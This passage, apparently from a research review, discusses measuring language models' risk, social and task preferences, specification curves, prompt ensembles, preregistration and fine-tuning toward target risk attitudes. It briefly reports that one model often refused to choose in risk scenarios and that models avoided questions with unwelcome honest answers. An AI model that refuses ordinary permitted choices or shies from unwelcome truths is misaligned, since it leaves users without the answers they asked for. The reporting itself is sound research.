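Neither experiment asked a model to choose a lottery, pay a price or order stock, so applying the results to these choices is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Context changed the answers most where no fact or calculation settled the question. The choice between a cheaper supplier and a faster one is like this, but the choice between a sure payment and a gamble is different because a model can calculate the expected values in any context.

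Mikaelson and colleagues provide some evidence on risky choices. They made small changes to format and wording, and also varied who would receive the payoff (a user, another model or the model itself), what the payoff was, and whether the prompt described an abstract bet or a realistic situation. Newer models were more consistent across these changes than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly treated the scenarios as numerical gambles. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk and responded more to the subject matter. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

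Consistency isn't always desirable in these tests. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many leading models paid little attention even to legal constraints in a scenario, which a good agent should not ignore. They note that different situations may call for different attitudes to risk, but that a model whose attitude changes with the situation is harder to predict from a test. However, their scenarios changed the decision itself rather than the task for which the model made it. They also warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict how it acts as an agent.

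Studies of realistic tasks usually have the opposite limitation. The mock-shop study placed the choice in a working task but did not vary that task. Khan and colleagues came closer to doing so. They had five models compare 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, in the context of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. But these contexts also assign a role, and a hiring manager and an applicant want different things from a letter.

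A more direct test would place the same purchase in several tasks, such as answering a request, writing a procurement report and restocking a warehouse. Each prompt would state the same buyer, budget and intended use, so the task gave the agent no reason to prefer a different product. Researchers would write several versions of each prompt and, for each version, raise the price of one product until the agent chose it half the time. If that price varied more between tasks than between versions of the same task, willingness to pay measured in one task would poorly predict willingness to pay in the others.

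## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other tasks

If a measured preference is a real property of a model, it should help predict what the model does in other tasks. A model that avoids risky portfolios in a test should also take fewer risks when it manages a simulated fund. This is a stricter test than invariance, because the task itself changes as well as its presentation.

Researchers can observe a model's preferences in several ways. A stated preference is what the model reports about itself, such as "I am cautious with money". A choice in a test is a pick between options, usually without consequences. In a longer task, the model takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

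Measured preferences predict other choices well within the same kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' pairwise choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But when Zhou and Ackerman used these preferences to try to motivate the models to perform better on a task, they found no reliable effect. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed in the reward, so the result doesn't prove that the preferences have no influence on behaviour, but it does show that predicting more choices of the same kind is weak evidence of such influence in other tasks.

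### Separating values from decision errors

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared models' choices in the fifteen tasks mentioned earlier with their behaviour in three games. They tested Gemma 4 (31B), Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen 3.8 (27B). In each round of a game, both players receive 10 tokens and pick a number from 0 to 10. The model's partner is a simple program, and the prompt states the rule the program follows.

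- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that regrows, but collapses if they take too much.

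The players' choices also help or harm the environment, in units that never count as earnings. Leaving out a constant scale, the utility function is

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

X is the model's earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome. θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ are the weights on earnings, equality and the environment. Altruism, θₐ, is the share of the earnings weight placed on the partner's earnings.

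Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the model and 0.9 to its partner, and only earnings matter. In a single round, a selfish model (θₐ = 0) keeps the token. A model with θₐ = 0.5 values keeping it at 0.5 and contributing it at 0.75, so it contributes. The model starts contributing when θₐ exceeds about 0.31.

With more rounds, a contribution no longer proves generosity. If the partner copies the model's last move, a token contributed now costs a selfish model 0.4 and brings back 0.9 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute, and one that looks only at the current round will not, although both want the same thing. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences together with five features of how a model decides, and call the result the Preference-Behavior Model:

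- Discounting applies to later rounds. In the example, the selfish model stops contributing if it values the next round less than 0.44 times as much as the current one.
- Limited planning, ω, is the probability that the model considers only the current round.
- Precision plays the same role as κ in the rule with a position term.
- Repetition is a bonus in log-odds for the number chosen in the previous round.
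- The lapse rate, ε, is the probability of a random pick among the eleven numbers.

The probability of an action a is then

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a) + ωp_one(a)] + ε/11

where p_full applies to a model that plans all remaining rounds and p_one to a model that considers only the current one. If a far-sighted model would contribute everything 90% of the time and a short-sighted one 10% of the time, then with ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11 the model contributes everything 63% of the time. An analyst who ignored planning and lapses would explain the missing contributions by weaker preferences. The separation isn't perfect, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, because different mixtures of values and errors can fit the same choices.

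### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three models looked generous in the choice tasks, with an altruism of about 0.5, but their altruism was close to zero in every game. In the example above, an altruism of 0.5 implies contributing the token in a single round, while a value near zero implies keeping it. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games.

Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the choice tasks to predict the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games, so poor planning can't explain the gap.

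Coherent preferences could still explain the gap. The other person in the choice tasks is a passive recipient, while the partner in the games follows a disclosed rule, which may make it look like a machine. Tokens for the environment support a stated cause or retire emission permits in the choice tasks but produce abstract units in the games, and a model could consistently care about the causes and permits but not the units. Each game also had only one description, so its wording may have contributed. The generosity measured in the choice tasks still predicted behaviour in the games poorly.

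The models were more consistent when their persona specified what to value. The researchers wrote 24 profiles, 23 of which imply definite weights. Across these 23, intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.83 in the choice tasks and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. The table gives some of the average estimates.

| Preference | Intended value | Estimate from games | Estimate from choice tasks |
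|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Weight on earnings | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| Weight on earnings | 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| Weight on earnings | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Weight on environment | 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |
| Weight on environment | 1 | 0.762 | 0.945 |

The models followed extreme instructions fairly well, but in the games they barely distinguished a weight of one third on earnings from a weight of one half. The average of 0.762 in the last row combines estimates that differ greatly between games. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

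### Prediction from one game to another

Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the choice tasks did. Abels and colleagues fitted the Preference-Behavior Model in one game and applied it to another without adjusting any parameter. They compared its predictions with those of an imaginary player that knows the persona's intended preferences and maximizes them almost perfectly. The transferred model predicted the chosen number at least as accurately in 15 of the 18 combinations of language model, first game and second game. The collective-risk dilemma was the best game to predict from, perhaps because it combines a personal cost, as in the public goods game, with the risk of a shared loss.

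Better predictions of single choices did not always mean better predictions of their consequences. Models fitted in the common-pool resource dilemma predicted payoffs and environmental outcomes in the public goods game less accurately than the imaginary player did.

The comparison also favours the transferred model because the imaginary player almost never makes mistakes, while real models do. Knowing how often a model errs or repeats itself improves a forecast but isn't evidence of a stable preference. The estimated weights are better evidence. For earnings and the environment, the weights from one game were generally closer to those from another game than to those from the choice tasks.

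These results average over the 23 personas, so part of the consistency between games may come from the persona instruction, which was the same in both. Without a persona, altruism was near zero in all three games, which suggests that the model is somewhat consistent even when it isn't told what to value. But the games use the same tokens, range of actions and kinds of partner, so they test whether preferences carry over only between similar tasks.

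### Models that perform the tasks they choose

The main evidence for stable preferences comes from choices that have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. They use "revealed preference" only for choices like these and call hypothetical choices stated preferences.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words. In the second, they chose which of two questions from a set of 200 to answer, and in the third, they chose between professional tasks from nine industries. In the first experiment, the models picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing metaphors. Among the nine models that always reason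 before answering, this difference correlated strongly with general capability (0.83).

All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, an effect the researchers put at 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. With a gap that size, a model would choose the question with the unwelcome answer over an otherwise similar one only 14% of the time. The models largely agreed about types of question (typical rank correlation 0.79) but agreed less about industries (about 0.5 to 0.6).

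More capable models had stronger preferences and violated transitivity less often. For questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of violations was −0.67, or −0.60 when models with a strong position bias were excluded. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a non-significant correlation of −0.25. The apparent link between capability and coherence on professional tasks may therefore come largely from weaker models that chose according to the order of the options.

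The prompt told the model to perform the task it picked. This makes the choice less hypothetical, but the performance adds little independent evidence about the model's preferences and doesn't by itself test whether they predict behaviour in other tasks. The study also doesn't test whether a shopping agent, which can't decline a request for a product recommendation, handles such requests worse.

In one study, what models wrote freely did predict their later choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to invent 20 questions that would produce similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of real questions from Quora. Style may explain part of this, since the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model wrote the invented questions but not the Quora ones.

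### Self-described risk attitudes and risk-taking

Asking a model how much risk it likes takes less work than observing its choices. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers predict behaviour in 11 models. The risk task was a card game in which each extra card can bring a gain or a loss. The models answered two questionnaires: one about this game, which asked, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, and one about the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits.

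For each model, the researchers varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questionnaire, then checked whether conditions that produced bolder answers also produced bolder play. When the model answered and played in the same conversation, the correlation for the specific questionnaire was 0.22. In separate conversations it was 0.12, though the drop was not statistically significant. Big Five scores did not predict play in either case. In people, broad traits also predict behaviour weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while specific intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

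Noise accounts for part of the weak correlation between the models' answers about risk and their play. Between the two arrangements, the answers correlated at only 0.23 and the play at 0.41. With measurements this unreliable, even a perfect underlying link would produce a correlation of only about √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31. The result therefore shows that the questionnaire predicts behaviour poorly, but not that the models' statements and behaviour are unrelated.

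As in the budget tasks, a model that sees its earlier answers may give later ones that match them. This probably happened in a test of sycophancy, where the correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour fell from 0.47 when both were in one conversation to −0.07 when they were in separate ones. In a test of how honestly models reported their confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. When the researchers pooled all four of their tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 (70B) stayed consistent across conversations. Personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable but no better at predicting how they played the card game.

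In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers. They calculated how these numbers differ between, for example, descriptions of a bold person and a cautious one, then added that difference to the model's internal numbers while it answered a questionnaire or played a game. They used the card game and a task in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it.

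Differences based on descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed play in none of 40. Differences based on the model's own choices changed play in all 16 tests but had weak, inconsistent effects on the answers. Only differences based on direct instructions for the task, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, often changed both. But after the researchers removed cues such as references to large quantities, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

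The researchers could also make the models' descriptions of themselves agree with their play. When they added one difference that changes the descriptions and another that changes play, both moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the difference that changes the descriptions, models described themselves as cautious while taking more risk, or as risk-seeking while taking less, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

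The most discouraging result for prediction between tasks comes from the two games. Both measure how far a player goes for a reward, but a difference based on choices in one kept only 7% of its effect in the other. In these small models, turning over more cards seems to have little to do with pumping the balloon more. People's risk-taking also varies between domains, but retains a common component.

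### The step to longer tasks

All this evidence comes from short tasks. Abels and colleagues' games lasted at most five rounds. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, and Kocielnik, Song and colleagues measured single decisions. None of these studies tested whether a model's preferences in a choice experiment predict the same model's behaviour in a long-running business or trading task.

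A long task could weaken the link between measured preferences and behaviour because the agent keeps reading its own earlier decisions. If an agent values two suppliers equally, but having just used one adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it again, the agent will reorder from its previous supplier 73% of the time. If the first order depended on which supplier was listed first, the list order would also influence later purchases, and those purchases would not reveal a preference between the suppliers.

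A direct test would also need many models. With the twelve whose risk aversion Buchanan and Foster estimated, the correlation between β and the share of money an agent keeps in volatile assets would be significant at the 5% level only if it exceeded 0.58 in absolute value. Personas could create more variation within each model, but the experiment would then mostly measure whether the model follows the same instruction in both tasks.

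## Specification curves and prompt ensembles

Order, wording, format, persona and context can all change a model's choices, so a result from one prompt contains an error that repeating the prompt can't reduce. Measuring that error requires many prompts. A prompt ensemble is a sample of equivalent prompts used in place of one, so the margin of error includes the variation between prompts. A specification curve plots the result under every defensible version of an experiment and shows which design decisions change the result.

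### False precision from repeating one prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model takes the riskier of two portfolios, averaged over all reasonable ways of asking. Each prompt has its own long-run share of risky choices. Let σb be the standard deviation of these shares between prompts, and σw the standard deviation of single answers around the share for their own prompt. With K randomly drawn prompts and n runs of each, the variance of the average answer is

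σb²/K + σw²/(Kn)

More runs of the same prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose σb is 0.15 and σw is 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for an answer coded as 0 or 1. One prompt run 1,000 times has a variance of 0.0225 + 0.00025, so its standard error is about 0.151. Twenty prompts run 50 times each also take 1,000 runs, but their standard error is about 0.037.

A researcher who ignores the differences between prompts would calculate the standard error from σw alone. The last column of the table shows how often a 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true average.

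| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error from σw alone | Actual standard error | True coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 46% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.151 | 16% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.150 | 5% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 94% |

With a single prompt, extra runs narrow the confidence interval but make the estimate hardly more accurate, so the interval misses the true average more often. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real comparisons of chatbots, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew. In two other applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all the measured sources of variation. Adding questions doesn't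 solve the problem either, because asking about 500 lotteries instead of 50 under one prompt leaves all of σb² in the variance.

### How many prompts and how many runs

To estimate σb, a researcher can run a pilot with several prompts and several runs of each. The variance of the observed prompt averages is σb² + σw²/n, so subtracting σw²/n leaves σb². In the example with 20 prompts and 50 runs, the averages would have a variance of about 0.0275, of which 0.005 is noise from the runs. The standard error can be calculated without this subtraction, by dividing 0.0275 by 20 and taking the square root, which again gives 0.037. This estimate is uncertain when there are few prompts, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors either way with four prompts, compared with 2.1 with 20.

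Running each prompt once causes the opposite error, because random variation between answers then looks like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt may therefore overestimate the effects of prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, ran each version once and so treats its estimate of the prompts' share of the variance as an upper bound.

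If writing and checking a new prompt uses as much of the budget as c runs, the most precise design for a given budget runs each prompt (σw/σb)√c times. With the values above and c = 20, that is about 15 runs per prompt.

Wording isn't always a large source of error. In Messing's test of safety ratings, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But those tasks have correct answers or a written standard, and a choice between two acceptable portfolios has neither. Buchanan and Foster's rewordings affected some models' risk aversion much more than others', so a value of σb from one model is a poor guide to its value in another. Messing recommends running a small pilot for each application, then directing resources at whichever source of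 error is largest. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes a similar calculation to decide whether an audit of brand recommendations needs more repetitions or more models.

### The population of prompts

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of all the prompts to which the researcher wants the result to apply. A set of paraphrases that one person wrote quickly is rarely such a sample. An ensemble of only near-synonymous prompts would give a small σb and a margin of error too narrow for the prompts that users write. The prompts also need to be independent. Twenty prompts adapted from four templates may provide little more information than four prompts if most of the variation is between templates.

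Sometimes the population of prompts is very small. If a company's purchasing agent always receives the same instructions in the same layout, the company only needs to know how the agent behaves under those instructions, and the right test is to run the agent on them repeatedly. The result no longer applies once someone edits the instructions.

Prompts in an ensemble must also be versions of the same request. Messing requires them to share the task, the content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is less strict. It treats a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates looking up documents as three samples from one population of common strategies. The stricter rule is better for economic choices. Reasoning before answering can change a model's choice considerably, and the operator usually controls whether the model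 reasons, so this effect should not be counted as part of the margin of error.

### How to draw a specification curve

A specification is one complete set of experimental decisions: model, prompt, order, format, sampling settings and rules of analysis. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) introduced a way to show the results of many specifications together. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) had already proposed a closely related method, multiverse analysis, which covers all reasonable ways of preparing a dataset. Both methods began as responses to selective reporting in research on people.

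The researcher begins by listing every decision and its defensible options. An option belongs on the list if it tests the same hypothesis, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another option. The working paper *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) illustrates this with a study whose analysts claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The analysts had to decide which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, which other variables to include, which regression to run and which statistical effect would count as support. The options combine into 1,728 specifications.

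The researcher removes combinations whose choices are inconsistent with each other. When Steegen and colleagues reanalysed a study of fertility and religious belief, five decisions gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 that used one measure of a woman's cycle length to exclude participants and a different measure to calculate her fertility. If too many combinations remain, the researcher can run a random sample.

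The next step is to run every specification and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. A panel under the curve shows which options produced each estimate. In the hurricane data, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths, and only 37 of the 1,728 estimates were statistically significant.

The panel helps researchers see which decisions matter. In Steegen and colleagues' example, some results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was significant when these women were counted as single, but not when they were counted as in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues concluded that a clearer question would have made the decision unnecessary. Similarly, if a model's risk-taking depends on whether it treats the money as a pension or pocket money,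 the researcher can state which it is in the prompt.

Finally, a permutation test checks whether the curve as a whole could have arisen by chance. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricanes' names 500 times, which broke any link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. The original data had produced 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least as many, so the original result could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.85). They also reanalysed an experiment that sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Distinctively Black names reduced the number of replies in all 90 specifications, and the reduction was significant in 85. Shuffled data almost never produced so many significant results (p < 0.002).

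This test suits experiments that assign a treatment at random, such as adding a "best-seller" claim to one of two products. It is less useful for a quantity such as risk aversion, because researchers rarely want to test whether it is zero. For such quantities, the size and causes of the spread are more informative.

Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed the same data in every specification, but a change of prompt requires new answers from the model, so the estimates would vary by chance even if the prompt had no effect. Suppose a model would take the risky option 50% of the time under each of 2,430 specifications, and the researcher runs each one 50 times. The observed shares would still range from about 25% to 75%. The plot therefore needs a margin of error for every estimate, or a comparison with the spread that chance would produce.

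### An anchoring experiment with 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, drew such a curve for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment combined the following options:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- a system prompt with a human-like persona, one with an incentive, or none
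- a high, medium or low anchor distance
- an anchor delivered through a comparison, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally
- five estimation questions
- outliers included or excluded

These make 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The index ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

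A researcher could therefore have published evidence for human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro adds that a statement like "we find consistent evidence across three models from different families" would not protect readers, because the researcher could have picked, out of nine models, three whose results agreed.

The curve combines nine models, each with 270 specifications, and would still be wide if each model had a fixed tendency to anchor but those tendencies differed greatly. It therefore doesn't show that any single model is this unstable. Some of the width may also come from a real effect of the anchor's distance. A separate curve for each model would be more informative about invariance. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models anchor.

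The anchoring questions also ask for an estimate, not a preference, so the result can't be applied to choices between lotteries. There doesn't yet seem to be a published specification curve for language models' choices about risk, time or giving. The closest are Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiment on early and late payoffs and Gu and colleagues' questions about risk and fairness, but neither study sorted its results by specification or tested them as a whole.

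### Preregistration

Trying another prompt takes seconds and costs cents, so researchers can run hundreds of specifications and report the one that gave the result they wanted, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues, which examined research that uses language models to label data. It found that someone could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt.

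Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on language models, which asks researchers to record:

- the exact version of each model, its sampling settings, its limits on length and retries, and the date of access for commercial models
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment
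- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, with the outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule for the former
- how they will treat refusals and malformed answers
- every model, prompt and setting in their robustness checks, with a commitment to report all the results

A plan can include rules for later stages, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Researchers also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

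Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. Sharing the code doesn't replace preregistration, because it lets other researchers repeat the final experiment but not see the earlier versions. A dishonest researcher could still explore widely and then register the version that worked, and the template's only obstacle to this is that they would have to lie about their pilot tests.

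Registering an experiment with one prompt also doesn't show whether the result depends on that prompt. As Steegen and colleagues point out, committing to an arbitrary decision in advance doesn't make it less arbitrary. Wang and colleagues recommend a standard temperature, seed and dialogue format, which makes studies comparable but doesn't measure how results differ between prompts. Simonsohn and colleagues and Vaccaro both suggest registering the entire set of specifications and the rule for summarizing it. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, add that researchers who can run only a small selection of specifications should register that selection, because choosing it gives them another chance to influence the result.

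### A design for a lottery experiment

A researcher could measure how stable a model's risk aversion is by having it compare gambles with sure payments. The outcome would be the model's certainty equivalent divided by the gamble's expected value, which makes results comparable across gambles and formats.

| Factor | Options | Treatment in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Gamble first or second | Average, and report the position term |
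| Labels | Letter A on the first or the second option | Average, and report the letter term |
| Wording | 20 versions | Average, and include σb in the margin of error |
| Format | Choice between two options, or a stated value | Report separately |
| Persona | None, neutral description, irrelevant detail, cautious investor | Report separately |
| Context | Question alone, client email, investment report, automated trade | Report separately |

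The factors give 2 × 2 × 20 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 2,560 combinations. Order and labels don't apply when the model states a value, so the 1,280 combinations with the stated-value format reduce to 320, leaving 1,600 specifications in total. With five gambles, and eleven sure payments per gamble in the choice format, running every specification once takes 72,000 questions per model. This is realistic, since Trhlik and colleagues collected more than that from each of their models. A researcher with a smaller budget could run a random sample of the specifications.

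A factor belongs in the average if no coherent chooser could have a reason to react to it and the researcher wants a result that applies whatever its value. Order and labels meet this condition, and they add no sampling error because the design includes both options for each. The researcher uses the mirrored correction to combine the two orders. For commercial models, a curve fitted across the eleven payments can provide the log-odds it needs. Wordings belong in the average too, but the 20 versions are only a sample, so their spread counts towards the margin of error. Each version should reword the persona and the context along with the question. Otherwise, a difference between two contexts might come from a single phrase.

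Researchers should report results separately for each format, persona and context, because an operator usually knows these in advance and a coherent chooser may have reasons to respond to some of them. A neutral persona description is the control for the other personas. If an irrelevant detail changes the model's choices, the researcher reports a violation of invariance rather than averaging over it.

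Each model then has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 estimates of risk aversion, each averaged over 20 wordings. Messing likewise treats prompts as a random sample but models as deliberate choices, whose differences an average would hide. The researcher should estimate σb separately for each of the 32 combinations, because Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change the effect of a persona. If most of the 32 estimates agree within their margins of error, a measurement from one context is a reasonable forecast for the others. If they don't, an operator can use the table of estimates to decide which setting to test.

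### Which specifications count, and how much

Critics of specification curves object that poor specifications make a result look less stable than it is. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute over an analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that many findings in political science are fragile. Auspurg replied that many of these specifications violated basic statistical assumptions, and that the estimates were more stable without most of the unjustified ones. A set of prompts can have the same fault, because a model's choices are weak evidence of its preferences when a lottery is mistranslated or the model misreads a payoff table.

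The remedy is to exclude poor specifications by a rule that doesn't depend on the result. For a lottery experiment, the researcher could require the model to restate the payoffs correctly under each prompt, and register that requirement in advance. Much of the spread may remain after such filtering. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 runs in which AI agents independently analysed the same data. An automated auditor rejected about a third of the runs. For one of the three datasets, some approved analyses still found a positive effect and others a negative one.

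Researchers can also exclude too many prompts. A message with spelling mistakes and a missing currency sign is a poor test of a model's preferences, but a shopping agent may receive thousands like it. Such a message belongs in the set if the researcher wants to predict the model's behaviour with real users, but not if the aim is to measure its preferences under clear instructions.

Another objection is that a curve gives every specification equal weight, so a factor with many similar options strongly influences the average. Suppose a model takes the risky option 20%, 30%, 30% and 80% of the time in four contexts, for an average of 40%. Adding three more versions of the last context raises the average to 57%, although the model hasn't changed. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a related mistake, the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common estimate is the one most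 likely to be correct. Steegen and colleagues consider a simple average fair when all the options are plausible.

For a deployed agent, researchers can take the weights from usage records. If 70% of the agent's purchases follow a direct request, that context should have a weight of 70% in a forecast of its overall spending. A random sample of real prompts weights the contexts this way automatically. Without such records, researchers can show how the average changes under several sets of weights, or report only the separate results.

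Even with suitable weights, an average over contexts may not match any of them. In Trhlik and colleagues' country experiment, the gap in rank between richer and poorer countries averaged about 2.1, which was far above the gap for video scripts and slightly below the gap in each of the other four contexts. Someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, such as the largest premium an agent would pay in any context, needs the extreme values instead.

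Linde, Sun and Chan therefore argue that readers should always interpret estimates together with the specifications that produced them. The usual plot makes this difficult. The hurricane data have 1,728 specifications, which make the panel below the curve unreadable, and the published article on the method shows only 250 of them. Linde, Sun and Chan propose a decision tree that splits the estimates by the most influential decisions and leaves out the other decisions.

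A tree can also reveal interactions, which simple averages for each factor hide. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices between early and late payoffs would show only a moderate order effect when averaged over all stated horizons. A tree that split the results by horizon and then by order would separate the horizons where order determined almost every choice from those where it made no difference.

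## Training and prompting for more stable choices

If a model's choices depend on the prompt, a developer can train it further, and an operator who can't train it can change how they ask. Either remedy may give the model a different preference, make its answers to one prompt fit a single utility function, or keep its answers the same when the presentation changes. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a model that always buys the safest fund, however the prompt describes the funds, is consistent and invariant but makes the wrong choice for a client who wants growth.

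### Training a target risk attitude

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two values of β, the risk aversion in the utility function V = μ − βR. The targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. The model's β was 0.0091 before fine-tuning, so both targets meant lowering its risk aversion.

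For each pair of portfolios, they converted the target utility into the log-odds that the model should give the two answers:

log(P(A)/P(B)) = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

Δμ is A's expected return minus B's, and ΔR is A's average squared return minus B's. Suppose A returns 8% with a standard deviation of 30%, and B returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. Then Δμ is 3 and ΔR is 839. With κ = 1, the target log-odds are 2.92 for β = 0.0001 and −0.78 for β = 0.0045, so the model should pick A 95% of the time with the lower β and 32% of the time with the higher one. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its log-odds closer to the target.

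The estimated β on portfolio pairs not used in training was 0.000087 for the lower target and 0.00456 for the higher one. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall slightly outside when the intervals are computed from their standard errors. The misses hardly matter economically, since they change the comparison in the example above by at most 0.05 percentage points of return.

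An earlier version of the training aimed mainly at these log-odds. The final version added penalties for violations of invariance. One penalized the sum of the log-odds gaps in the two orders, which is twice the position term and should be zero. Others penalized any preference between identical portfolios and any change in the odds when a dominated third option appeared. The table compares the results, and its last column divides the average effect of the dominated option by κ to convert it into points of return.

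| Version of Llama 3.1 (8B) | Estimated β | Identical options | Dominated third option | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0091 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 4.2 |
| Target 0.0001, earlier training | 0.0001 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| Target 0.0001, final training | 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0.1 |
| Target 0.0045, earlier training | 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.587 | 1.3 |
| Target 0.0045, final training | 0.0046 | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.6 |

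The earlier training for the lower target produced the right risk attitude but made the model treat identical portfolios less evenly than before. The added penalties probably corrected this, although other settings also differed. The earlier version's target still included an estimate of the model's original position bias, and its final κ at β = 0.0001 was smaller.

For the higher target, the final training made the model's choices more stable when a dominated option appeared but slightly less consistent with one another. The transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958. Five of 120 triples of portfolios now formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

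Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models in both orders, but they report results only from untrained models for other wordings and for prompts that ask for reasoning. This gap matters because a single rewording moved the untrained Llama's β to 0.00015, close to the lower target. A model trained to a β of 0.0045 under one wording may have a different β under another. The experiment also covered only portfolios, so it doesn't show whether the new risk attitude would affect an insurance purchase.

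### Prompts, examples and training compared

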